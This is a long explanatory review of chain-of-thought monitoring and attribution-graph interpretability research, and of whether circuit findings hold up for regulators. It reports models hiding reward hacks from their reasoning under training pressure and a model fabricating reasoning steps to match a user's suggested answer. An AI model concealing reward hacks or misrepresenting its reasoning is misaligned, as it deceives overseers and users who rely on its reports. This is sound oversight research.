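### Why partial reasoning is still worth reading

Korbak and colleagues argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that chains are useful even though they are incomplete. To carry out a complicated harmful plan, a model would probably need to store intermediate results and build on them. An ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers, so any sufficiently long series of steps has to pass through the written chain. Looping lets a model take more steps before writing, but the number is still limited. The argument therefore still holds for sufficiently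 long tasks, though Astra's results suggest that those tasks now have to be considerably longer than they did in 2025.

Comparisons with monitoring actions alone support this view. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the research paper behind OpenAI's December 2025 evaluations, found that monitors that read a model's chain of thought outperformed those that saw only its actions, and that longer chains were typically easier to monitor. OpenAI has also said that its chain monitoring would probably have caught the agents involved in the 2026 hacking of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, if it had been running. This evidence comes from looking for misbehaviour, and it shows less about whether a person can use a chain to check an ordinary answer, where the written steps help only if they contain the mistake.

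If a chain includes a plan to exploit a flaw in a test, an auditor also has something definite to investigate, but the hint test shows that the auditor learns little when a chain doesn't mention one. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) therefore recommends reading chains alongside other safety methods rather than instead of them.

Developers may be able to train models to write more informative chains. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes chains that lack the necessary information from chains that contain it in a form that is hard to read, and treats missing information as the more serious problem. It reports improvements across several settings after training models specifically to be monitorable, but it is unknown whether these would survive further training.

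Other kinds of training can have the opposite effect. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small experimental run that put direct training pressure on the chain. During the run, the share of the model's reward hacks (ways of scoring well without properly doing the task) that went unmentioned in its chain rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If suspicious passages become rarer after such training, the model may therefore be cheating less, or it may only be writing about it less.

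Many users see only a summary of the chain. If the summary doesn't mention the friend's 6 tablets, the user can't tell whether the chain did. Davies and Bearman say companies withhold the raw chains because competitors could use them to train their own models, and because the chains sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. They recommend giving access to qualified outsiders instead. Several developers have already shared raw chains with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, for a pilot risk assessment.

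## Tracing parallel computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

Even a complete chain of thought leaves out whatever a model computes while producing a single token. Researchers have to examine the activity inside the model to find those computations. In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers on a way to do this. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from October 2024. The Claude models of 2026 are much more capable and may well solve the same problems differently.

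The method produces an attribution graph, which maps the influences that led to one output token on one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues found several chains of computation running in parallel on almost every prompt they studied.

### How to build an attribution graph

Most of a language model's layers have two main parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes the information at each position using artificial neurons. The neurons are hard to interpret because a single one may respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore work with a more readable substitute:

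1. Train a replacement for the MLPs. It consists of features, units that often correspond to a recognisable concept such as Texas. Training rewards a close match to the original MLPs and penalises having many features active at once. The largest replacement for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.
2. Run one prompt and record which features are active. The replacement is imperfect, so the researchers add "error nodes", which make up the difference without explaining it. They copy the attention patterns from the original model.
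3. Calculate how much each active feature influenced later features and the output.
4. Prune the graph by removing whatever had little influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by 20%.
5. Group related features by hand. Several features might respond to Texas in different contexts, for example.
6. Test the graph by strengthening or suppressing a group of features in the original model and checking whether the output changes as expected.

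The third step is simple arithmetic. If a feature $s$ has activation $a_s$, and the weight of its connection to a later feature $t$ is $w_{s\to t}$, its influence is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

The total input to $t$ is the sum of these influences. For example, with invented numbers, a Dallas feature with activation 4 and weight 0.5 would add 2 to the input of a Texas feature. Another feature with activation 3 and weight −0.2 would subtract 0.6. The total would be 1.4, and the Texas feature would become active if that exceeded its threshold. The influences add up this way only because the researchers hold the attention patterns from one prompt fixed, so the numbers apply only to that prompt.

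The sixth step matters because the replacement could produce the same output as Haiku in a different way. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to a replacement and to the model it imitated, the effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew in later layers.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it correctly continued with "Austin". Haiku might have identified the state as Texas and then recalled its capital, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences in its training data.

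The graph contains both routes. In the longer one, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while the word "capital" activates features that promote the names of capital cities. Together, the Texas and capital features activate features that promote "Austin". In the shorter one, some Dallas features connect directly to Austin features.

The researchers then altered groups of features in Haiku itself:

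| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress the Dallas features | Texas features weaken, and Haiku names other state capitals |
| Suppress the "capital" features | Features that promote capital cities weaken, but Texas features hardly change |
| Suppress the features that promote capital cities | Haiku gives an answer that isn't a capital |
| Replace the Texas features with California features | Haiku answers "Sacramento" |

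They found the California features by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. They also tried replacing Texas with places that aren't US states, which sometimes required a stronger change to the features.

The Sacramento result is good evidence that Haiku uses the Texas step. If the shortcut alone had determined the answer, Haiku would still have said "Austin". But the researchers suppressed features by pushing them to negative values, which is more drastic than turning them off, so the experiment doesn't show how much each route contributed without intervention.

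It also doesn't test the shortcut, which could partly be a product of the method. The replacement is a cross-layer transcoder, so each feature can contribute directly to the output of every later layer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found, in a toy model with known workings, that this type of replacement can turn a circuit with many steps into a sum of one-step circuits, which preserves the output but loses the real pathway. The paper also has preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models.

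Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then asks for the country that goes with Copenhagen. When they used a separate replacement for each layer, the graph had a path of seven Copenhagen features. A cross-layer replacement collapsed them into the first layer. The shorter path makes the graph easier to read, but a direct arrow from Dallas to Austin may stand for several steps in Haiku.

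### Adding 36 and 59

The two Dallas routes lead to the same answer, and either might be enough to produce it. The graph for 36 + 59 has routes that each supply only part of the answer.

One route estimates the sum, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. Another route works out the last digit, with features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 leading to a feature for sums ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the right answer. Ameisen and colleagues also describe a route of intermediate precision that helps narrow the estimate.

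Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 weakened the last-digit route and left the estimate mostly intact. Haiku answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should then have given 92, because 6 plus 6 is 12, but Haiku answered 91. The graph correctly predicted which route would break but was less reliable for predicting the exact answer.

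Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had reached 95. Haiku described the standard school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. But when the researchers traced the answer 95 in that conversation, they found the same estimating and last-digit features as before. They suggest that Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do addition through a separate process.

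The last-digit features also appear where a reader wouldn't expect addition. One prompt was a list of scientific citations ending with volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and Haiku had to supply the year. The correct year was 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal began. The graph included features from the 36 + 59 problem and others related to when the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the feature for adding 6 and 9 with one for adding 9 and 9, Haiku changed the year to 1998. Someone checking the citation would probably have assumed Haiku either remembered the date or made it up.

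### What sampled explanations leave out

If asked for ten explanations of how it added 36 and 59, Haiku would probably describe carrying the 1 in all of them. Their agreement might convince a reader that Haiku did the sum that way. But the graph shows an estimate and a last digit both contributing to the answer in a single run, which none of the explanations would mention.

A graph can also show possibilities that never appear in the output. Lindsey and colleagues had Haiku complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Before Haiku began the second line, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active. The line ended in "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed the features for that word, Haiku wrote a line ending in "habit".

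Sampling the second line many times might also produce one ending in "habit", but that wouldn't show that both words were already active while Haiku was writing about a rabbit. In 25 other poems, the researchers added features for a particular final word, and Haiku ended the line with that word 70% of the time. They found signs of planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, either because Haiku doesn't always plan or because the replacement model lacks features for some words.

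Graphs are most useful to a checker when a written chain claims a calculation that may not have happened. Lindsey and colleagues compared three cases:

| Problem | What Haiku wrote | What the graph showed |
|---|---|---|
| A problem that needs the square root of 0.64 | It took the square root of 64 | The same calculation |
| A problem that needs the cosine of 23,423 | It used a calculator | No sign of a calculation, so probably a guess |
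| Five times the cosine of 23,423, where the user suggests that the answer is 4 | The cosine is 0.8 | It divided 4 by 5 to get 0.8 |

In the last case, Haiku worked backwards from the answer the user suggested and presented the result as a step towards it. When the researchers changed the suggestion, the chain changed to match. With the square root, Haiku reached the right answer whatever the user suggested.

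Changing the suggestion is a version of the hint test, which needs no access to the inside of the model. That test alone would have shown that the user's answer affected the chain. The graph also shows how, by identifying the 4 and the 5 as the inputs to the made-up cosine. However, the researchers chose these problems because they already had a good idea of what they would find. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for would have a harder time.

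### Where the graphs fall short

The published examples are successes. Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

The graphs show what information attention moved from one token to another, but not why. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for the year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. Haiku correctly chose B. The graph traced this answer to features that respond to the correct option in a list, which were active on the token after the letter B. It didn't show how Haiku identified 1945 as the correct year, which is what a checker would want to know.

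Error nodes can also hide the important step. In one test, a user scrambled the letters in a request for a program to search for passwords, and Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

The graphs normally leave out inactive features, although these can matter too. For example, Haiku has features, active by default, that lead it to say it can't answer a question. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan suppresses them. If Haiku recognises a name but knows little about the person, the same suppression can lead it to invent an answer, partly because a feature that should have been active wasn't.

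The researchers also have to interpret and group the features themselves, so two analysts could draw different diagrams from the same graph. Addition is unusually easy to check, because they could test each feature against all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. These tests showed that they had mislabelled many features when they relied only on text examples. For instance, they had mistaken the feature for adding 6 and 9 for one that covers any sum ending in 5. No complete list of examples exists for a concept such as a harmful request, so similar mistakes there would be harder to find.

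Lindsey and colleagues say that tracing usually gives a clear overall picture within one or two hours, and that testing it can take longer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that the work takes a few hours for prompts of only tens of words, while a modern chain of thought can run to thousands of words.

For these reasons, Lindsey and colleagues warn against relying on the method for safety audits. It might expose a problem but could easily miss one, so finding none is only weak evidence that a model is safe.

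### Automating the analysis

Other groups have since built their own versions of the method. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe free software that can produce attribution graphs for small open-weight Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. People still had to label and group the features, and two projects in 2026 used language models to do this instead.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the whole process for Llama 3.1 8B. The system traces individual neurons instead of training a replacement model. It records which prompt words activated each neuron and which output words the neuron made more or less likely. It then groups neurons with similar records and uses language models to describe each group.

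A second language model tests each description by reading it and predicting how strongly the group will respond to each word. The score is the correlation between those predictions and the real responses, where 1 is a perfect match. For eight groups in the Dallas circuit, an expert's descriptions of what activated them scored 0.78 on average and the system's scored 0.77. For descriptions of what the groups did to the output, the expert scored 0.65 and the system 0.81. The comparison favours the system because the researchers kept the best of its 20 attempts at each description.

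Without human help, the system recovered a Dallas circuit much like the one in Haiku. When the researchers turned off a group labelled "Dallas Texas", the probability of "Austin" fell from 96.5% to 52.7%, and the probability of "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%.

Arora and colleagues also used the system to investigate a real failure. A user in a hurry has five pills left, can't remember which to take next, and complains that Llama's earlier advice was ridiculous. In 28% of runs, Llama gave harmful advice, such as taking all five at once. One group of neurons responded to the word "ridiculous". Doubling its activity raised the rate of harmful advice to 90%, and turning it off lowered the rate to 12%. Another group responded to the word "pills" and seemed to steer Llama towards safer replies. Turning that group off raised the rate to 88%, although about a fifth of the replies were then incoherent.

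An auditor could use a finding like this, because few people reading the harmful reply would suspect that the user's complaint had contributed to it.

A simpler approach is to give a language model descriptions of all the features and ask it to sort them into groups. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) did this with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and graphs from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Sorting cost about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with nearly 600 features. For 97 of 100 questions like the Dallas one, the method found a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas. Suppressing these groups lowered the probability of the right answer, and strengthening them raised it.

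The method worked less well on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to capture the known structure. A label such as "numbers" would accurately describe both routes in 36 + 59 but would not distinguish them.

When labelling graphs takes little effort, researchers can search for interesting ones without knowing what to expect. Patel and colleagues labelled graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia and had another model select ten for people to examine. Two of the ten were interesting. In one, Gemma had to name the Academy Award won by the film *La Maison en Petits Cubes*. It answered "Animated", but its graph also had groups for other categories, such as documentaries. Gemma had several possible answers active at once, but a reader would see only one.

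### Two pathways to one pronoun

A tidy graph with a few labelled groups is easy to believe. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) tested how much such a graph can leave out.

They studied a very small language model with 67 million parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. They divided the parameters themselves into pieces that add up to the original, instead of training a replacement for parts of the model. They looked for simple pieces, only a few of which are needed for any one input. This approach covers attention as well as the MLPs.

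One example is the sentence "The princess lost her crown." After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 58.6%. The graph has two main pathways to this word. One carries information from "princess" that the person is female. The other starts from the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely. Neither pathway would be enough on its own to choose "her", much as neither route in 36 + 59 is enough to choose 95. When the researchers removed one piece of the first pathway, the model's top prediction became "his".

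They made two versions of this graph, one with six pieces and one with 150. In the first test, they ran the model using only the pieces in the graph. In the second, they kept those pieces and searched for the most damaging way to turn the others on, fully or partly. If the other pieces had nothing to do with the answer, no combination of them should change it much.

| Graph | Probability of "her" with only its pieces | Probability of "her" with the most damaging combination |
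|---|---|---|
| Six pieces | 89.5% | Less than 0.05% |
| 150 pieces | 100% | 44.3% |

The six-piece graph leaves out the pieces that suppress other words, so its prediction fails once something activates those words. A reader could still easily take it for the whole explanation, because it does well on the first test and even gives "her" a higher probability than the full model does. The graph with 150 pieces is also incomplete.

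Bushnaq and colleagues believe the same problem affects much of the earlier research on circuits. It is a reason for caution about the Dallas diagram, which also shows a few groups from a much larger graph. Ameisen and colleagues say they deliberately did not measure whether simplified diagrams like this are enough to reproduce the model's behaviour, because the diagrams omit parts that are necessary but uninteresting. The changes they made to Haiku show that the groups in the diagram matter, but many other parts of the model could matter too.

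### Detecting errors from the shape of a graph

If wrong answers produce recognisably different graphs, a checker may not need to understand the graphs. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*. They replaced the model's MLPs with readable features and built an attribution graph for each step in its chains of thought. They then summarised each graph in numbers, such as how many features were active and how densely they were connected, and trained a program to predict from these numbers whether the step was correct.

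The main score is the probability that the program rates a randomly chosen wrong step as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing would score 50%. The last column shows how many correct steps the program would flag if it were set to catch 95% of the wrong ones.

| Type of problem | Score using graphs | Best score of any other method | Correct steps wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
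| Arithmetic | 92.5% | 76.5% | 37% |
| True-or-false logic | 75.9% | 58.8% | 79% |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 70.2% | 62.6% | 80% |

Training on labelled steps does not seem to be enough to explain why the graphs did better. Most of the other methods had no such training, but two were trained on labelled steps using the model's raw internal activity, and they scored only 53% to 56%. The graphs therefore seem to contain useful information that is hard to get from the raw activity with simple methods.

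The results on word problems are still too weak for everyday use. To catch nearly all the mistakes, a person would also have to check four-fifths of the correct steps. A program trained on one type of problem also did poorly on others. It scored 57% on word problems after training on arithmetic, and 44%, worse than guessing, after training on logic. Training on all three types largely solved this, but a user would still need labelled examples of the right kind. Zhao and colleagues say their method requires too much computation to be a practical checker.

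In some cases the graph also helped explain a mistake. Llama had to work out 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It added 5 and 9 to get 14, but multiplied by 7 too early and ended with 105. The program flagged the multiplication step, and the researchers traced the error to a highly active feature associated with multiplication. When they turned that feature off and ran the step again, Llama added 7 first and reached the right answer, 147.

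In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) use graphs to look for chains of thought that misrepresent how a model reached its answer. Tracing every token would take a lot of computation, so their system selects a few in each sentence, favouring those where the model was uncertain and a different choice would have changed what followed. It traces the computation behind those tokens to build one map of how the sentences relate to each other, then builds a second map from the model's internal representation of the same sentences. The more the two maps differ, the more likely the system is to classify the chain as unfaithful.

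Shen and colleagues report better results than earlier detectors on four sets of chains. But the labels for unfaithful chains are based on observable signs, since nobody has a complete record of what the model was doing. A detector could score well by learning those signs and might still miss a chain that is misleading in a less obvious way. The system also outputs only a single number, which gives a reader a reason to be suspicious but doesn't identify the false statement.

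In all of this work, the graphs help a researcher or another program. None of these papers tests whether seeing a graph helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. The closest test compared one expert's descriptions with a machine's, and a language model scored both. Ordinary users would also need a much simpler display, because Lindsey and colleagues say that even their interactive one takes some time to learn.

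## Whether two analysts find the same pathway

A map of a model's computations is useful as audit evidence only if a second competent analyst of the same model would reach a compatible finding. This doesn't always happen. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of how a neural network produced the same behaviour. Someone who read only one of them would have had little reason to doubt it. A third paper later found that both were partly right, and that their different methods made direct comparison impossible.

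### What European law asks for

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, puts extra duties on companies that provide high-risk systems, such as those that help select job applicants. Before selling such a system, a company has to write technical documentation that lets the authorities assess whether the system complies with the law. The European Commission's *Article 11* page has the current wording of this duty, and its *Annex IV* page lists the minimum contents. These include "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", an assessment of the technical measures that help users interpret the outputs, and signed and dated test reports.

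People affected by certain decisions also have a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the organisation that used the AI system, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. The explanations must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

Neither provision mentions circuits, the subsets of a model's components and connections that researchers say produce a given behaviour. A company could probably describe a system's general logic by explaining its design and what it optimises for, without tracing anything inside the trained model. A circuit diagram would mean little to a rejected job applicant. But a company might file one as evidence of how its system reaches decisions, and the authorities would need to know how far to rely on it.

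They have some time to work this out. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and left Annex IV unchanged. The documentation duty now applies from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The legislators cite delays in preparing technical standards as one reason for the changes.

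### One task, 15,840 analyses

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, used a multiverse analysis like the one on fertility and religion to measure how much a circuit finding depends on the analyst's choices. The circuit was in GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019, and the task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary".

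Each analysis had three steps:

1. Score each of the model's 32,491 connections by estimating how much the output would change if something else replaced the signal passing along it.
2. Keep the highest-scoring connections as the circuit, using a performance measure and a threshold to decide how many.
3. Turn the circuit into a statement for a regulator by fixed rules. The statement gives the part of the model where most of the circuit lies (early, middle or late layers) and how widely it spreads (sparse, moderate or distributed).

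The first two steps involve seven choices, such as what to put in place of a signal, how to measure performance and which sentences to use. Mahale took every option from published software and planned 18,480 combinations. One of the seven scoring methods crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 produced a statement.

The flip rate is the probability that two analyses drawn at random give different statements. If $n_c$ analyses out of $N$ give statement $c$, it is

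$$F=1-\frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Suppose ten analysts study a model, and five place a behaviour in the early layers, three in the late layers and two in the middle. There are 10 × 9, or 90, ordered pairs of analysts, and 5 × 4 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1, or 28, of those pairs agree. The flip rate is 1 − 28/90, or 0.69. Two analysts picked at random from the ten would therefore disagree 69% of the time, even though half of the ten gave the same answer.

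The actual flip rate was 73.2%, compared with a maximum of about 89% for nine different statements. The most common statement, that the circuit is distributed and mainly in the early layers, came from 41.1% of the analyses. The second most common, that it is sparse and mainly in the late layers, came from 28.5%. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their combined connections.

Mahale proposes a rule for deciding whether a company may file a statement like this. If $\pi^*$ is the share of analyses that give the most common statement, and $\alpha$ is the share of disagreement a regulator will tolerate, the company may file it only if

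$$\pi^*\ge 1-\alpha$$

Even a regulator who tolerated 20% disagreement would need 80% of the analyses to agree, about twice the share that did.

If everyone used the same performance measure, the most influential of the seven choices, the flip rate would still be 59.4%. In the strictest comparison, Mahale removed the circuit's spread from the statement and compared only circuits with the same number of connections. The analyses then disagreed about early, middle or late layers 27.1% of the time.

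### How much the size of a circuit explains

The two most common statements, which seem to contradict each other, mostly describe circuits of very different sizes. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections led to the same statement, which, given the counts, must have been the early-layer one. They account for 87% of the analyses that led to it. The late-layer statement presumably came mainly from the smallest circuits. An analyst who keeps 10,000 connections describes far more of the model than one who keeps ten, so it is less surprising that they place most of the circuit in different layers.

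The table compares circuits of equal size, including sets of connections that Mahale drew at random. These flip rates are for the full statement, including the circuit's spread.

| Connections in the circuit | Number of analyses | Flip rate | Flip rate for random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

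Overall, circuits of equal size were more stable than random ones, with a flip rate of 27.5% against 42.3%, so the method does find something. But about 40% of the equal-sized pairs are pairs of very large circuits, which always agreed, and without them the flip rate is about 45%. The agreement among the largest circuits is also weak evidence about the model, since random circuits of that size agree just as well. Circuits that large touch nearly every component, so the rules can give only one statement.

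Circuit size also affects the 4% overlap. If a circuit of ten connections lies entirely inside a circuit of 10,000, the two share only 0.1% of their combined connections. Pairs of exactly these sizes make up 18% of all pairs in the study.

Many of the small circuits may also be poor explanations. Accuracy on the task rose with circuit size, from about 51% to 95%. If an answer counts as correct when the circuit ranks the right name above the wrong one, as is usual for this task, then 51% is about what guessing would give. A careful analyst might accept a circuit with accuracy that low as part of an explanation, but probably not as a full account of the behaviour.

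This weakens one of Mahale's arguments. Some researchers think different circuits are often interchangeable versions of the same mechanism. Mahale replies that the circuits did not get the same sentences right, and that their agreement was barely above chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.015). But two circuits that are both close to guessing would also have a kappa near 0, whatever the model's real mechanism is. Kappa stayed below 0.05 for the more accurate circuits too. This is better evidence for Mahale's view, although circuits that are right 95% of the time have few errors to compare.

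The study has a single author and covers one small model and one task. The threshold excluded over half of its analyses, and one of the four performance measures accounted for 52% of the rest. Mahale planned to repeat the study on a second small model, Pythia-160m, but had not done so when the paper came out in August 2026.

The flip rate also gives every combination of settings equal weight, but real analysts might mostly use the same few defaults and so agree more often. Mahale didn't test attribution graphs like the ones for Claude 3.5 Haiku, so their flip rate is unknown.

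### Spare routes or an undecided method

When two analysts report different circuits for the same behaviour, both may be right. The model might contain two routes that can each produce the behaviour, in which case a full report would describe both. Alternatively, the evidence might fit many circuits equally well. Each analyst's software might then have picked one more or less arbitrarily, so the second circuit would not be evidence of a second route.

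Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks so small that they could list every possible circuit. They trained one to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or by checking separately whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is 1.

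The researchers found 85 circuits inside the network that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each had about 536 interpretations on average, and each interpretation assigned every neuron a logical step that matched its activity. Some of the circuits may be real spare pathways, and others may differ only by a connection that has very little effect. But the interpretations of a single circuit can't be spare pathways, because they describe the same neurons doing the same thing. The usual tests of an explanation were too weak to distinguish between them.

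The problem grew with the size of the network. When the researchers increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on as many as four tasks at once reduced the number. Language models learn many tasks, so they might be less ambiguous than their size suggests, but nobody can list all their circuits to find out.

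Even an arbitrary choice can change the result. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, used the same model and task as Mahale. One of the programs they tested tries removing each connection in turn and keeps those that seem to matter. They ran it repeatedly, changing only the order in which it considered components in the same layer. Of the 608 connections that appeared in at least one run, 174 appeared in all of them. The model was the same each time, so the differences came from the method.

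Chen and colleagues also found signs of real redundancy. Three connections form a chain from the model's input to its output, and this chain alone gets 86.7% of the sentences right. Removing any one of the three from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, so the model must have had another way to reach the answer. Removing any two reduced accuracy to about 31%. They argue that the alternatives are active during normal use, unlike backup components that take over only after damage. This is hard to establish by removing connections, because each removal damages the model.

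Their main result is less clear as evidence of spare routes. They searched for a second circuit while penalising any connection already in the first. Both circuits got every sentence right, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, of which they shared only 96. But when the researchers removed the first circuit, the model's accuracy fell to 46%, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's connections remained. If the second circuit were a complete spare, the model should have stayed accurate. Either the 96 shared connections matter a lot, or the rest of the model interferes with what is left.

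Low overlap can also exaggerate how much two findings differ. Across 20 circuits from the same kind of search, only 11 of 7,382 connections appeared in every circuit, but those 11 were over 90% accurate on their own. Two analysts could therefore report lists that have few connections in common and still have found the same most important part.

### Circuits that differ but do the same thing

A better way to compare two circuits is to test whether one can do the other's job. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In the copying task, a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, some other words and then A B C again, and should produce D. The researchers used common words in some tests and rarer ones in others, and extracted 75 circuits in all.

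The circuits for common and rare words looked different, but connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. The models may therefore not have a separate mechanism for each. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections that appeared under most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues conclude that the software picks one of many interchangeable circuits on each run. When connections can replace one another, a small change in the input can affect which ones the software keeps.

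A test can miss real differences, so the researchers also trained small models to follow two rules that they knew used different components. Their method correctly found that those circuits did different things. This makes the main result more convincing, though copying is a very simple task and the tests would have missed small differences.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how often one set of neurons can replace another. One question was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer "Scar", a model has to work out that the main character is Simba. Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activity on this question with their activity on a question about the main character. The model then answered "Simba". Yavuz also tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. For this question, the smallest subset that made the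 model prefer "Simba" had four, seven or eight neurons, depending on the model.

In three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, the full group of neurons changed the answer in 28 cases. In 17 of them, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less sure of its original answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was more sure. Yavuz chose the cutoff between less sure and more sure after seeing some of the data and calls the result exploratory.

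Simple arithmetic could produce this pattern, because the neurons' effects roughly added up, so it need not mean that an unsure model has more spare routes. Suppose the right answer leads by 3 points and each of 12 neurons can reduce the lead by 0.6. Any six neurons can change the answer, so two separate groups of six can each do it. If the lead is 5 points and the neurons' effects stay the same, it takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine must overlap.

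### Fixed standards or a range of findings

A regulator could require all analysts to use the same method. If it fixed all seven of Mahale's choices, two analysts would nearly always get the same circuit, and a company could no longer try many settings and file the most favorable result.

But a fixed method could also lead every analyst to the same wrong conclusion, as another of Yavuz's experiments shows. A small model answered questions about capital cities, choosing between two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. If the standard required only this test, analysts would all conclude that the 12 neurons help the model identify the right capital. But replacing the neurons' activity with values recorded on other capital questions changed almost nothing, so they seem to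 supply a nearly constant signal that has little to do with any particular city.

Regulators could also standardise the wrong thing. In Mahale's study, the choice of replacement for a signal and the sentences used to produce it together explained most of the variation in circuit size. But fixing how signals are replaced would reduce the flip rate only from 73.2% to 70.1%.

Lan and colleagues want researchers to develop guidelines gradually on a public platform, where people can also post failed replications and criticisms that would not make a paper of their own. They warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour, and say nobody should rely on such a system until researchers have tested it in practice. *Position* (2026) instead argues that researchers should disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims.

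The other main option is to report the whole range of findings. Under Mahale's proposal, a company would list every setting a competent analyst could defend, publish its rules for turning circuits into statements, and report how many analyses agree. The regulator would not have to decide which setting is correct. A regulator that saw 41% for early layers and 28% for late ones would know not to rely on either.

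However, a company could pass Mahale's test by making its statement vague enough. The circuits with 10,000 connections agreed perfectly, but so did random ones. The company should therefore also have to show that random circuits would fail, a comparison Mahale made but did not include in the filing rule. As with any multiverse analysis, the company would also choose which settings to list, so it could leave out those that give an awkward answer.

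Reporting a range also takes a lot of computation. Makou and colleagues needed about 736 hours of graphics-processor time for their copying experiments, on models far smaller than current commercial ones. They suggest repeating the search a few times and keeping only the connections that appear in most runs. This should remove many arbitrary differences but could also discard a real spare route that the search finds only occasionally.

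Combining the two remedies seems more useful than using either alone. A standard could require minimum checks, such as testing that the circuit performs the task and comparing it with random circuits, and the company could report how its finding varies with the choices the standard leaves open. For some questions, an authority may not need a circuit. A company could test a recruitment system for bias by changing the names on résumés, as Macar and colleagues did, and file the results with the test reports that Annex IV already requires. A second analyst could repeat that test without choosing how to trace a circuit, although they would still have to choose the names and résumés.
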